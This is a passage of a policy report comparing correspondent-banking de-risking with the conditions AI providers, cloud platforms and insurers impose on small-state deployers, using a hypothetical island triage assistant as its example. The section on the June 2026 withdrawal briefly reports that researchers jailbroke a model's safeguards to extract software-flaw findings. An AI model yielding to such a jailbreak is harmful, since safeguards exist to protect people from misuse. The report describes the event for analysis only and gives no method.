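There is little sign in the Pacific that countries kept or regained their correspondents by improving their compliance, as defenders of the pressure hoped. The Cook Islands, whose laws scored well compared with its neighbours', lost 70.6 per cent of its foreign counterparties between 2011 and 2022, the largest fall in the region. Kiribati, with a much smaller financial sector, lost 40.7 per cent. *The Decline of Correspondent Banking in Pacific Island Countries* lists dozens of measures that governments took, from new laws to national identity systems, and concludes that some may have slowed the decline but that the measures did not significantly strengthen the region's banking links.

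Belize is a more striking case because correspondents closed most of their accounts there in the year after its reviewers, satisfied with its new laws, had ended their special monitoring. The laws may have helped persuade the British bank that later vouched for the Belizean banks, but the American bank behind it accepted the payments because another bank had taken over the checking.

Better laws and bank withdrawals often occurred in the same places, but nearly all countries passed laws and nearly all lost correspondents, so there is little evidence that one led to the other in the way the theory requires. The threat of losing access seems to have moved governments most while their banks still had accounts to lose. Once a correspondent had left, it had no further influence, and a government that kept reforming had to hope that someone else would notice.

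Lagarda and Verastegui estimate that countries recovered 40 to 70 per cent of the lost inflows after FATF delisted them. They suspect that the rest did not return because correspondent relationships are costly to rebuild, though their data cover flows of money, not accounts. A bank that closed an account has to pay for the full set of checks again to reopen it, so revenue that would have justified keeping the customer may not be enough to justify taking it back.

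Regulators can add to the difficulty. Mottley told the committee that a Caribbean bank had asked a small community bank in Florida to be its new correspondent. Attendees at a 2018 conference in Nassau heard that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises US national banks, had questioned the Florida bank's strategy. Two years earlier, the same regulator had advised banks not to close whole categories of accounts without considering each customer's risks.

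## What model providers can require of deployers

A correspondent bank could impose conditions on a respondent through a questionnaire, a contract and the threat of closing the account. Model providers have similar means, and they publish their standard terms. The health ministry in the hypothetical triage case would meet these conditions in a set order, starting with a list of eligible places and ending, if things went badly, with a suspended account. Some of the conditions would make its patients safer, while others would only limit what the provider could lose.

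### The list of supported places

The ministry's program would reach the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one piece of software send text to another and receive an answer. To use it, the ministry must be in a place the provider serves. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, publishes a list of supported countries and territories for its API. Customers who use the API anywhere else, or offer it to people there, risk having their accounts "blocked or suspended".

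In June 2026, OpenAI's list of countries where its API was supported included every member of the United Nations except Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia, Syria and Venezuela, so it covered even the smallest members, such as Tuvalu and San Marino. The list did not follow those of the Financial Action Task Force, since it included both Myanmar, which was on the task force's black list, and Papua New Guinea, which was on its grey list.

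Dependent territories did worse, with none on the API list. OpenAI's June list for its chat service, *ChatGPT Supported Countries*, included twenty, among them Bermuda and the Cayman Islands, but left out Jersey, Guernsey, the Isle of Man and Gibraltar. That month, Google listed all six of these territories as places where customers could use the API for its Gemini models. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, included none of the six in its April list for the Claude app, *Where can I access Claude?*

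| Place | OpenAI API | ChatGPT | Gemini API | Claude app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuvalu, San Marino | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bermuda, Cayman Islands | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Jersey, Guernsey, Isle of Man, Gibraltar | No | No | Yes | No |
| Cook Islands, Niue | No | No | Yes | No |
| Puerto Rico | No | No | Yes | No |
| Guadeloupe, Martinique | No | Yes | No | No |

The companies don't explain the gaps, and several are hard to read as decisions about risk. Puerto Rico is American territory with about three million people, so OpenAI and Anthropic almost certainly count it under the United States. Google left out Guadeloupe and Martinique but named Réunion and French Guiana, though all four have the same legal status as parts of France. It also named Heard Island and the McDonald Islands, which are uninhabited. The companies seem to have compiled these lists from standard tables of place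 names, with some mistakes, rather than by studying each market.

Jersey is a harder case because it is not part of the United Kingdom, though Britain is responsible for its defence. OpenAI may still count it as British. A Jersey firm might also be able to buy a model through a cloud company. Google tells customers in places missing from its list to "try the Gemini API in Vertex AI", its cloud service. A place's absence from a provider's list therefore does not prove that the provider refuses customers there.

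But the customer bears the risk of guessing wrong. Suppose a Jersey trust company builds its client checks on OpenAI's API, assuming the United Kingdom's entry covers it. If OpenAI disagrees, the company could lose its account, and it might have trouble paying even before that. OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories* warns that using a payment method from outside the listed countries "will result in you being blocked". By December 2026 that page referred readers to what appears to be a single list for ChatGPT and the API, so Bermuda's different treatment on the two June lists may have ended.

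Bermuda is also the clearest sign that good local regulation does not get a jurisdiction onto the lists. Its financial regulator was drafting AI guidance for banks and insurers even though, on the wording of the June list, those firms could not use OpenAI's API directly. Tuvalu was on the list despite having no comparable regulator. Correspondent banks, by contrast, counted the quality of a country's supervision for or against every bank in it.

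### Identity checks

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* require customers to cooperate with "reasonable requests for information", including requests to verify their identity and their use of the service.

OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* describes the checks an organisation may face before it can use certain models or products. OpenAI may ask for its legal name, address, registration or tax number, and a description of its activities or intended use. OpenAI may then compare the answers with official registers and run "compliance or risk screening". Someone at the organisation may also have to photograph an original identity document from a supported country.

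This is a know-your-customer check, which verifies who a customer is and what it will do with the service. It is much less thorough than a correspondent bank's review of a respondent bank. OpenAI does not list the customer's national laws or regulators among the things it checks, so at least under the published rules, a hospital's standing does not depend on whether its government has passed an AI act.

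Small administrations could still have trouble with OpenAI's verification rules. One person can verify only one organisation, and OpenAI may block someone who tries to verify more. If a single IT officer looks after an island's hospital, tax office and port, someone else would have to verify the second organisation. OpenAI does not override results by hand or give further details of a particular decision. Caribbean banks complained of similar treatment by correspondents that left without explanation. Failing OpenAI's check has milder consequences, though, because the customer keeps the access it already had.

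### What the usage policy demands of a triage service

A usage policy sets out what customers may do with a model. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* also applies to customers who get Claude through a cloud company or an authorised reseller, so the ministry could not avoid it by switching to one of them. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in companies' terms.

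The first part of the policy prohibits certain uses for all customers. Many of these prohibitions concern crimes, such as writing malware, but some would restrict a government in ways its own laws do not. Customers may not use Claude for predictive policing, to score people's trustworthiness without notifying them or getting their consent, or to pick out content for a government to censor. In a country without a data protection act, these may be the most specific written limits on what the police can do with AI. However, Anthropic may agree to different restrictions with "certain governmental customers" if it judges the safeguards adequate.

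The second part covers uses that could seriously affect a person's health, money or legal rights. It names triage explicitly, and sets two conditions for such advice:

- A qualified person must review the recommendation before anyone relies on it, and must have the authority to change it.
- The person concerned must be clearly told that AI helped to produce the advice.

In the triage case, the nurse could be the reviewer. She would have to consider each grade of urgency, not just click past it, and the ministry would have to let her overrule the program. The ministry would also have to tell patients that AI was involved, though not which model. It would break the policy if it later let the program send grades straight to patients at night, when no nurse was on duty.

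These safety requirements match one of Shareef's proposals for small islands, a human reviewer who can overturn a decision. He also proposes keeping logs of automated decisions, which Anthropic does not require for high-risk advice. The ministry could therefore have complied fully and still been unable, after the stroke, to show an inquiry what the program had recommended.

Some of the policy's requirements also depend on local law. The reviewer needs a professional licence only where the law requires one for the work. Elsewhere, training or experience is enough, and the customer has to judge whether the reviewer has it. If a customer's national law conflicts with Anthropic's requirements or adds to them, the customer should follow the law. The same rule would therefore be stricter on an island with a strict nursing council than on one without.

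### Duties passed on, and clauses that protect the provider

A deployer has to pass some of its provider's conditions on to its users, much as a respondent bank had to make its clients answer its correspondent's questions. Under Anthropic's commercial terms, the ministry's users must also follow the usage policy, and the ministry must warn them that factual statements in the model's answers need to be checked independently. The ministry is responsible for all activity under its account.

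The warning could help a nurse who trusts the program too much. It also helps Anthropic, which can point to it if someone complains about a wrong answer. Several other clauses also help both patients and Anthropic, but others don't protect patients at all.

| Condition | Provider | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| A qualified person reviews medical advice | Anthropic | Safety |
| Patients learn that AI was used | Anthropic | Safety |
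| Users must check factual statements | Anthropic | Safety, and protection of the provider |
| The customer proves its identity and explains its use | Anthropic, OpenAI | Safety, and protection of the provider |
| The customer must be in a listed place | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | Unpublished |
| The customer defends the provider against certain claims | Anthropic | Protection of the provider |
| Liability stops at twelve months' fees | Anthropic | Protection of both parties, mostly the provider |
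| The provider may suspend service without liability | Anthropic | Protection of the provider |

Suppose the ministry paid Anthropic $30,000 in the past year and the program's mistake led to a much larger bill. The ministry could recover at most $30,000, and the terms rule out compensation for indirect losses, including the cost of a replacement service. It would have to bring the claim in English before an arbitrator in San Francisco, under California law. Customers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom arbitrate in Dublin instead.

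The patient's family is not bound by this contract and could try to sue Anthropic. The ministry would then have to defend Anthropic and pay any judgment if the claim related to data the ministry had supplied or to the ministry's use of the model in breach of the usage policy. The limit on liability does not apply to this duty. In return, Anthropic defends its customers against claims that the model or its output infringes copyright or other intellectual property.

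These clauses give the ministry a strong financial reason to be careful, but they weaken the provider's reason to check. Anthropic's terms shift much of the cost of a customer's misuse onto the customer. A correspondent bank examined its respondents because American authorities could fine it for what passed through their accounts, and it could not transfer a criminal penalty to a bank in Tonga by contract.

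### Monitoring and suspension

Anthropic can see the text customers send and the answers they receive, a much fuller view than a correspondent bank has of the families behind a payment. Automated classifiers, small AI systems that look for signs of harmful requests, can block an answer while the model is still generating it. A safeguards team also looks for breaches of the policy.

A provider can detect some kinds of misuse from the text it receives, such as a request to write ransomware, whatever country the request comes from. But the text sent from the clinic would look the same whether the nurse thought hard about each grade or accepted every one without reading it. Anthropic may ask the ministry how it uses the service, but the commercial terms give it no right to visit the clinic. The American companies that Van Loo studied often reserved a right to inspect their business partners,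 because the conduct they cared about happened on the partners' premises.

A provider can therefore enforce its prohibitions on cybercrime and weapons far better than its requirement for human review. The requirement still has some value without inspections, because an honest ministry will probably follow it and a breach could have serious consequences for the ministry after an accident. But a ministry short of nurses has a reason to let the review become a formality, and Anthropic would be unlikely to notice.

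When Anthropic suspects a breach, it can warn the customer, slow or limit service, suspend it, or terminate it. For a material breach, the contract gives the customer 30 days' notice and a chance to fix the problem. Anthropic can also end the contract without giving a reason on 30 days' notice, compared with the three months' notice Citibank gave Belize's central bank.

Suspension can be immediate. Anthropic may suspend a customer that it reasonably believes is breaking the rules, and it promises only reasonable efforts to give notice. It may also suspend service if the law prohibits providing it, or if providing it would cause "a material increase in the cost." The cost ground is similar to the condition under which correspondent banks end relationships. If a new law made it expensive to serve customers in a particular country, Anthropic could use this clause to stop serving them, even if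 they had broken no rules.

### Restricted tiers for the strongest models

Providers can restrict a customer's access without closing its account. For the most dangerous abilities, they offer versions of the model with different safeguards and require more evidence from customers who want fewer restrictions.

Computer security is the main example because the skills used to find a flaw in a hospital's network can also be used to break into it. Anthropic's Mythos models are very good at this. One wrote an exploit for an already disclosed Windows flaw in 31 minutes, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). OpenAI similarly gives unrestricted access to its cyber-capable models only to vetted security researchers, government partners and corporate partners.

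As of October 2026, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three tiers of access. The lowest, Defense Access, covers work such as analysing malware and responding to attacks, and most operators of critical infrastructure need nothing higher. Red Team Access is for organisations that test defences by attacking them with permission. Specialized Access covers the riskiest tests of systems such as power grids and interbank payment networks. Anthropic reviews every application for this tier with the US government.

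An island hospital could realistically obtain Defense Access. It would have to verify itself as an organisation, describe its security work and confirm that it uses multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity when staff log in) and replaces its API keys at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026 the login method must also resist phishing, and permanent keys are no longer allowed. Anthropic aims to decide within two days. It takes the applicant's word for the controls at this stage, but the conditions are precise and cheap enough for a small IT department to meet. Of all the providers' terms, these come closest to making a weak customer improve.

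The higher tiers suit large countries better. An in-house team needs proof of an established security programme, such as a recognised certificate or a bug bounty that has run for a year. A small testing firm without certain international credentials needs at least two certified testers. Small jurisdictions with few specialists may have to hire an outside firm, which must then apply itself and get a further approval to work for clients.

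A small state's central bank would probably need Specialized Access to use Claude for the riskiest tests of its national payment system. American officials would then help decide whether it could. The central bank might have to explain the weak points of its payment system to a foreign government in order to test them.

Refusal does less damage here than in correspondent banking. A refused applicant keeps access to the general models and any lower tier it has obtained, and can reapply after seven days. Belize's banks had no reduced version of dollar clearing to fall back on. However, Anthropic may narrow or withdraw an approval at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

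### The withdrawal of June 2026

So far, providers have set the conditions themselves. In June 2026 the US government changed who could use two models by giving an order to their provider.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while only a small group of partners working on defensive security could use Mythos. Amazon researchers then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards, known as a jailbreak, and got it to identify several software flaws. The government learned of their report.

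At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June (Saturday morning in Tuvalu), Anthropic received an export control order to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputed the reason for the order, calling the flaws minor and already known, and reported that the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic complied by disabling both models for everyone.

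Anthropic cut off Americans too because it "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Buying through a different supplier did not help customers. Amazon's cloud business announced that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions", according to LBC, a British broadcaster. Older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, continued to work. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

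On 26 June the US government let Anthropic restore Mythos to over 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). In a letter of 30 June, the Commerce Department ended the licence requirement for both Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (quoted in Cyber Security News, 2026, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). Anthropic restored access the next day.

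Foreign and American users alike lost Fable for a little under three weeks. They had been able to use it for only three days, so few can have depended on it, and they could go back to Opus 4.8. Foreign organisations lost more with Mythos, because American ones got it back first. On 30 June Anthropic was still discussing with the government when its international partners would regain access. An announcement on 1 July said that access to both models had returned, but gave no date for those partners.

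The triage assistant would most likely have kept working, because a ministry seldom moves a clinical service to a new model within three days. If the ministry had switched that quickly, the assistant would have stopped without warning on a Saturday morning. Under its terms, Anthropic would have owed the ministry nothing for the interruption. The government had addressed its order to Anthropic, so the ministry would have received no decision it could appeal.

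In correspondent banking, a respondent bank could at least try to satisfy its correspondent, and a government could pass the laws that FATF wanted. But no deployer abroad could have met the condition in the June order, because it was based on nationality rather than conduct. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, a critical commentary, called the decision arbitrary because it followed no formal test or agreed threshold.

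Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans, so the order aimed at foreigners also cut off American companies. That probably increased the pressure to settle the matter quickly. A provider able to check nationality reliably could obey a similar order by disconnecting only foreign customers, which would make a small jurisdiction's access easier to cut off.

The government has since kept a role in releases. According to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that, under pressure from the administration, it would initially give its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of federally vetted entities. In early August officials reportedly completed a "voluntary framework" for the most advanced models but declined to publish it. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the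 framework is voluntary in name only.

*The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026), an article in the legal journal Lawfare, lists questions about the framework that outsiders still could not answer in October, including whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. A ministry planning to buy an advanced American model cannot read the rules that may decide when it gets one, whereas banks in small states could at least read section 312 and the examiners' manual.

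### Open-weight models as an alternative

A deployer that won't accept a provider's conditions can instead use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's continuing permission. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that a developer loses control of a model once it has published the weights, the numbers the model learned in training. The developer cannot stop a copy already on the ministry's own server by limiting the places it supports or suspending an account.

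Governments also have less control over open-weight models. Khawam thinks export controls can still reduce the risks, but only if they are applied at the right points in the chain. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the US federal government only a narrow path to regulating these models.

Open-weight models still come with licences, though some allow almost any use. Meta's licence for its Llama 4 models bars companies based in the European Union from using the versions that handle images, so a developer can exclude a whole jurisdiction even when it releases a model's weights. The Chinese company Moonshot AI asked only very large businesses using its Kimi K2 model to display the model's name, and a service for an island of 90,000 people would not reach its threshold of 100 million monthly users.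 To enforce such a licence, a developer has to find the breach and go to court, whereas a provider that runs the model itself can cut off the customer's access.

The best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, were some months behind the strongest closed ones in late 2026. How much that matters depends on the task. Anthropic reran the test that had led to the June order and reported that the open-weight Kimi K2.7 identified the same software flaws as Fable 5 and reproduced Fable's demonstration of how to exploit one of them. The test covered only a few flaws, and Anthropic had an interest in the result because it wanted to show that the jailbreak had revealed nothing special. A model some months behind may be good enough for sorting patients by urgency, though the ministry would have to test it on its own patients to know.

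After the stroke, the inquiry wanted to know whether the model had changed the week before, which the ministry could not establish with a closed model. If the ministry ran an open-weight model on its own server, it would know, since nobody else could alter that copy. Patients' data could also stay in the country. Shareef had expected small states to have to wait for both.

In exchange, the ministry would lose some protection, because nobody outside would watch for misuse or require a nurse to review the grades. If the country had no law on the subject, the ministry might face no outside rules at all. Strict conditions from a provider could therefore push some deployers towards models that nobody monitors, much as closed bank accounts may have pushed remittances towards cash couriers. A provider that wants its safety requirements to hold has to keep them less troublesome than switching to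 the free alternative. Correspondent banks seldom had this problem, because a Tongan bank had no freely available alternative for clearing US dollars.

Downloading a model to escape a provider's terms is also harder than it sounds. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 500 gigabytes even if engineers compress each parameter to half a byte. To answer quickly, it has to fit in the memory of specialised chips. A ministry would need several of these chips, reliable electricity and someone who could repair the system, even at weekends. A smaller model might run on a single machine but would probably make more mistakes. Most small deployers would find it easier to rent chips from a cloud platform, which has its own terms and can also close their accounts.

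## What cloud platforms can require of their customers

A ministry that runs an open-weight model will probably rent the chips from a cloud platform such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud. A ministry that keeps using a closed model still needs servers for its own program and patient records. Either way, the platform owns the machines, bills the ministry and can switch the service off. Researchers and American officials have proposed using this control to enforce rules. They mainly wanted to find companies training very large models and to stop foreign hackers, so few of their proposals deal with how a hospital uses AI.

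### Four roles for a platform

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, argue that firms supplying computing power should help governments regulate AI. They compare the job to that of airlines, which check passengers' identities and refuse to board some of them, and to that of banks under anti-money-laundering rules. They give platforms four roles:

| Role | What a platform can do | What it cannot see or control |
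|---|---|---|
| Securing systems | Guard buildings, update hardware, run firewalls, keep customers' work separate | How a customer manages its passwords, staff and data |
| Keeping records | Store who the customer is, how it pays, and which machines it used for how long | What the customer's program told its users |
| Verifying customers | Confirm identity, estimate the amount of computing, recognise the training or running of a very large model | Which data or safety tests the customer used |
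| Enforcing rules | Slow, limit or close an account | Which particular model the customer is running |

Security is probably the most useful of these to a small state. Heim and colleagues judge that a platform's ordinary defences and sensible precautions by the customer can together stop opportunistic attackers, but not skilled and persistent ones. Many customers, surely including a ministry with two IT staff, could not reach even that standard alone. But the ministry still decides who can log in, so the platform's locks and cameras would not help if the nurses at a clinic shared one password.

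Platforms already keep records for billing. After the stroke in the triage case, the platform could tell the inquiry when the ministry's server had been running and how much work it had done. It could not report the urgency grade the program had given the patient unless the ministry had saved the grades, and even then the file would belong to the ministry.

Confidentiality matters most in verification. A platform can estimate how many calculations a customer has made from the number and type of chips and the hours of use. It can probably also tell when a customer is training a very large model without reading the customer's data. To learn more, it would have to look at the customer's code or data, which customers pay platforms to keep private. Some platforms sell "confidential computing", which hides data from the platform even while the platform's chips process it. The same technique might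 one day let a customer prove that it had run a required test without revealing anything else, though Heim and colleagues expect this to need more research.

An island government has good reason to keep a foreign platform out of its patients' records, but without access to them the platform cannot tell a careful clinic from a careless one.

A platform can easily enforce its rules by closing a customer's account, or more mildly by slowing the service or stopping one task. Its terms of service can also be stricter than the law. But closing the ministry's account would do more damage than cutting off its access to the model, because the platform also holds the patients' records. If only the model stopped, the clinics could go back to sorting patients by hand.

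Heim and colleagues did not have such customers in mind. Their definition of a compute provider excludes ready-made AI services, and they want regulators to concentrate on the few companies that develop or run the most capable models. They explicitly aim to avoid burdening small customers.

### The know-your-customer proposal

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes a plan borrowed directly from banking. An American cloud platform would have to identify any customer whose computing passed a set threshold. It might ask for proof of incorporation, the names of directors, the birth dates and home addresses of the company's owners, and the purpose of the work. It would also watch for changes in use and report high-risk customers to the US government.

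One possible sign of high risk is that a customer comes from a country on FATF's black list, which included no small jurisdictions at the time. Still, the suggestion would apply a list made for banks to computing, and banks went beyond what FATF asked when they used its grey list to score customers.

The threshold is a total number of calculations, which platforms can work out from their bills because they charge by the chip-hour. Egan and Heim suggested starting at about the amount used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, which they estimated cost $50 million to train. Only a handful of models would have reached that level at the time. Platforms could set warnings at 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold. A customer that reached the threshold without completing the checks would lose access.

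A small deployer would be far below this level. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at roughly 2 × 10²⁵ calculations. Suppose the ministry runs an open-weight model continuously on eight rented Nvidia H100 chips, each able to do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second. The chips could do at most 2.5 × 10²³ calculations in a year, so the ministry would need about 80 years to reach the threshold. If it used a closed model through an API, it would need no AI chips of its own. The scheme also covers only the training of models, and Egan and Heim left the computing used to run finished models for later work.

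This design avoids the worst problem of correspondent banking, the fixed cost of checking small customers. Egan and Heim expected most customers to be either far below the threshold or well above it. Those above it would be spending tens of millions of dollars, usually after negotiating with the platform's sales staff, so checking them would cost little relative to the revenue. But because the scheme ignores small customers, it cannot improve their conduct, and it would not make the island ministry test its triage assistant.

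Egan and Heim also drew warnings from banking. American banks largely ignored their duty to report large cash transactions until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports. Customers then split their deposits to stay under the $10,000 reporting limit. A developer could similarly split its training among several platforms, and antitrust law may limit how much information the platforms can share with each other.

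### The identity rule of January 2024

Egan and Heim suggested full checks above the threshold and light checks for everybody. In January 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, proposed something close to the light checks in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The proposed checks would have applied to the island ministry. The bureau was worried about foreign hackers who rent American servers, attack from them and move on before investigators arrive.

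American platforms would have had to verify the identity of every foreign customer, however little computing it used. Each platform would have written its own procedure, subject to minimum requirements, and collected the customer's name, address, source of payment, email address, telephone number and the internet addresses from which it logged in. For an organisation, the platform would also have had to verify the identity of anyone who owned at least 25 per cent of it or exercised "substantial control" over it. A health ministry has no owners, but the platform might have asked for the details of the minister or chief official as the person who controls it.

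The proposal required a platform's procedure to include a way to correct cases where honest customers failed the checks, and to specify whether those customers could keep using their accounts in the meantime.

Local resellers would have faced heavier duties. An island IT company that rents servers from an American platform and sublets them to the hospital and the port, for example, would have needed its own identification procedure that met the same minimum standard. The platform would have had to give that procedure to the US government on request, and to end the relationship within 30 days if evidence showed that the reseller was not following it. A respondent bank is in much the same position, since it has to check its own clients to keep its account.

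The proposal would also have let the commerce secretary bar accounts for customers in an entire country, or set conditions on them, if a significant number of people there were using American cloud services for cyberattacks or reselling them to attackers. The measure would have taken effect 30 days after publication. The secretary would have had to weigh the harm to legitimate business, whether the country had a legal assistance treaty with the United States, and how much it had helped American investigators. A government with few lawyers may give investigators little help even if it has no wish to protect hackers. A jurisdiction that registers companies for foreigners might also have attracted attackers who had never been there.

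Like section 312 of the PATRIOT Act, the rule would have put the penalties on the firm that had to check its customers. A platform that broke it could have faced civil or criminal penalties, so it would have had a reason to drop customers it found hard to verify. Some firms that commented on an earlier outline warned of substantial compliance costs, and others doubted that the checks would stop capable hackers.

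The rule did not take effect. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, still listed it as proposed in March 2025, and no final version seems to have followed by December 2026. It would also have required platforms to report foreign customers who trained large models, but that requirement rested on President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

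### Country tiers and the rule of November 2026

In its last days, the Biden administration tried a different approach, the AI Diffusion Rule. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* (2025) explains that the rule required a licence to export advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions that depended on the destination. Eighteen close allies could import chips with few limits. Macau and countries under an American arms embargo could expect refusal. Every other country had a national ceiling equal to roughly 50,000 advanced chips.

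The top group of eighteen allies included no small states. Its smallest members, Ireland and New Zealand, have more than five million people each. Luxembourg, Malta and Iceland were in the middle group with Tuvalu, Belize, India and Brazil. Countries were not grouped by the quality of their AI regulation, and a small state could not have moved up by passing a law.

The classification would have mattered little to most small states. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips needed no licence and did not count towards the ceiling, and few island governments will ever want that many. The rule also covered only chips that crossed a border, so it did not stop a ministry from renting servers in the United States. Being in the middle group would have been a serious handicap only for a place such as Luxembourg, if it hoped to host large data centres.

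The tiers never came into use. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, but on 13 May the Bureau of Industry and Security announced that it would not enforce it. The bureau formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026, according to a law firm's briefing, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In the meantime, the Commerce Department drafted another worldwide permit system for AI chips, then withdrew it in March 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits*, 2026).

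The November rule also introduced the control in force at the end of 2026. Since 2009 the bureau had held that renting out computing power was not an export, so a Chinese company could use chips in Malaysia that nobody could have shipped to China without a licence. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) describes this gap. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to supply a large amount of computing to companies from arms-embargoed countries or Macau. A company counts as being from one of these places if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered there.

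A "large amount" means more than 12 million points on the bureau's scale of chip performance. One H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 of them. A data centre that was already above the limit has 90 days to obtain a licence.

The rule applies by nationality, and its threshold counts the chips of all covered customers together. A private clinic in Macau, a Chinese territory of about 700,000 people, might rent two chips from a data centre in Thailand. The clinic alone would be hundreds of times below the threshold, but its chips count towards the same total as those of every large Chinese company the data centre serves. An operator close to the limit could apply for a licence or turn some of these customers away, and the clinic would be among the least costly to lose. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating customers from the places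 the rule covers from the rest.

The rule imposes no such limit on Tuvalu, Belize or Jersey. Their hospitals can rent computing from an American platform, and no American rule in force requires the platform to ask whether they use it safely. To improve conduct there, platforms will have to use their own contracts.

### Microsoft's copyright commitment

Some contracts reward customers for keeping safeguards in place. Since 2023, Microsoft has promised to defend paying customers who are sued for copyright infringement over a model's output, and to pay if they lose. To qualify, customers who build their own services on Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft sells OpenAI's models, must meet the conditions listed in Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations*.

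Suppose the island's health ministry uses this service to write leaflets about diabetes, and a textbook publisher sues because one leaflet repeats two of its pages. Microsoft will take over the defence if the ministry can show that it had met these conditions:

- The program gave the model a standing instruction to avoid infringing copyright. Microsoft supplies sample wording.
- The ministry had tested the program for copied text, had dealt with any significant copying that kept recurring, and had kept a report of the results.
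- A filter that blocks known protected text was on.
- A second filter, which blocks jailbreaks, was also on.

If an official had switched off a filter because it slowed the program down, and the leaflet dated from that week, the ministry would have to answer the publisher's claim without Microsoft's help. The promise also does not cover trademarks, according to TechTarget's *Microsoft Copilot Copyright Commitment explained*, so the ministry would have to handle any claim over a logo that resembled another company's. When Microsoft adds a condition for an existing service, customers have six months to meet it.

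Microsoft has little supervising to do under this arrangement, because it needs to look at a customer's evidence only when the customer asks for help. The customer does the testing, keeps the records and bears the loss if they are missing. Serving a tiny ministry therefore adds almost no checking work, so Microsoft has less reason to drop it than a correspondent bank had to drop a small respondent bank.

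The weakness of these conditions is that nobody finds out about a breach until there is a claim. A ministry that does not expect a lawsuit could ignore them all for years without consequence. There seem to be no published figures on how many customers meet the conditions, or on how many would have met them anyway without the promise.

### Whether the design could carry safety requirements

One condition of Microsoft's legal protection is that customers keep a filter against jailbreaks on. This already does more than protect copyright, because the filter also makes it harder to get harmful instructions out of the program. Microsoft is in effect rewarding customers for using a general safeguard.

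A platform could go further and offer to defend a health ministry against injury claims if the ministry had kept certain safeguards in place. In the triage case, the ministry might have to save every grade the program gave, record which version of the model produced it, let nurses overrule it, and test the program on local patients once a year. Each safeguard would leave evidence that the ministry could produce after an accident. Saving the grades would go beyond what Anthropic's usage policy requires. The records could show whether nurses had accepted every grade within two seconds for a year, which neither the platform nor the model provider could learn remotely.

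Injury claims would be much harder for a platform to cover than copyright claims. Microsoft built the filters that block copied text, so it controls much of the copyright risk it has taken on, but it has no control over whether a clinic has enough nurses. A platform that promised to pay for medical accidents would in effect be selling liability insurance, and it would want to set a price and a limit, as an insurer does.

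The promise of legal defence also has to be valuable to the customer. A copyright promise matters to a company that publishes a great deal in countries where rights holders sue. On a small island, a patient's family may find no lawyer willing to act against the government, or the law may limit what they can claim. The ministry would then gain little from being defended and would have little reason to do the testing. This arrangement probably suits a Bermudian insurer or a Jersey bank, which have wealthy customers and working courts, better than the clinics that most need the safeguards.

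Microsoft's conditions do not vary by country, so on paper a ministry in Samoa is treated the same as one in Germany. This helps only customers in places where Microsoft sells the service, and the list of conditions does not specify those places. The work of meeting the conditions is also mostly the same whatever the population. Testing a program for copied text and writing the report takes about as long for 90,000 citizens as for 80 million, and the smaller ministry may have nobody who knows how to do it. A platform could remove much of that difficulty by supplying ready-to-run tests, as Microsoft already supplies the wording of the instruction.

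## What insurers can require of AI users

Insurers routinely agree to pay for medical accidents, which a cloud platform would hesitate to do. If the triage assistant graded a stroke as fit to wait until Monday, the ministry's local insurer and its European reinsurer would pay most of the family's claim. They therefore have a financial reason to care whether a nurse reads the grades before acting on them, whatever the island's law requires.

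Insurers have acted on this interest before. In 1894 they founded Underwriters Laboratories to manage the new hazards of electricity. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) argues that insurers should follow this precedent with AI. Its co-authors include researchers, insurers and staff of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells insurance for AI.

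### How an insurer can change conduct

An insurer can put pressure on a customer at several points between the first enquiry and the payment of a claim. In the triage case, its options might look like this:

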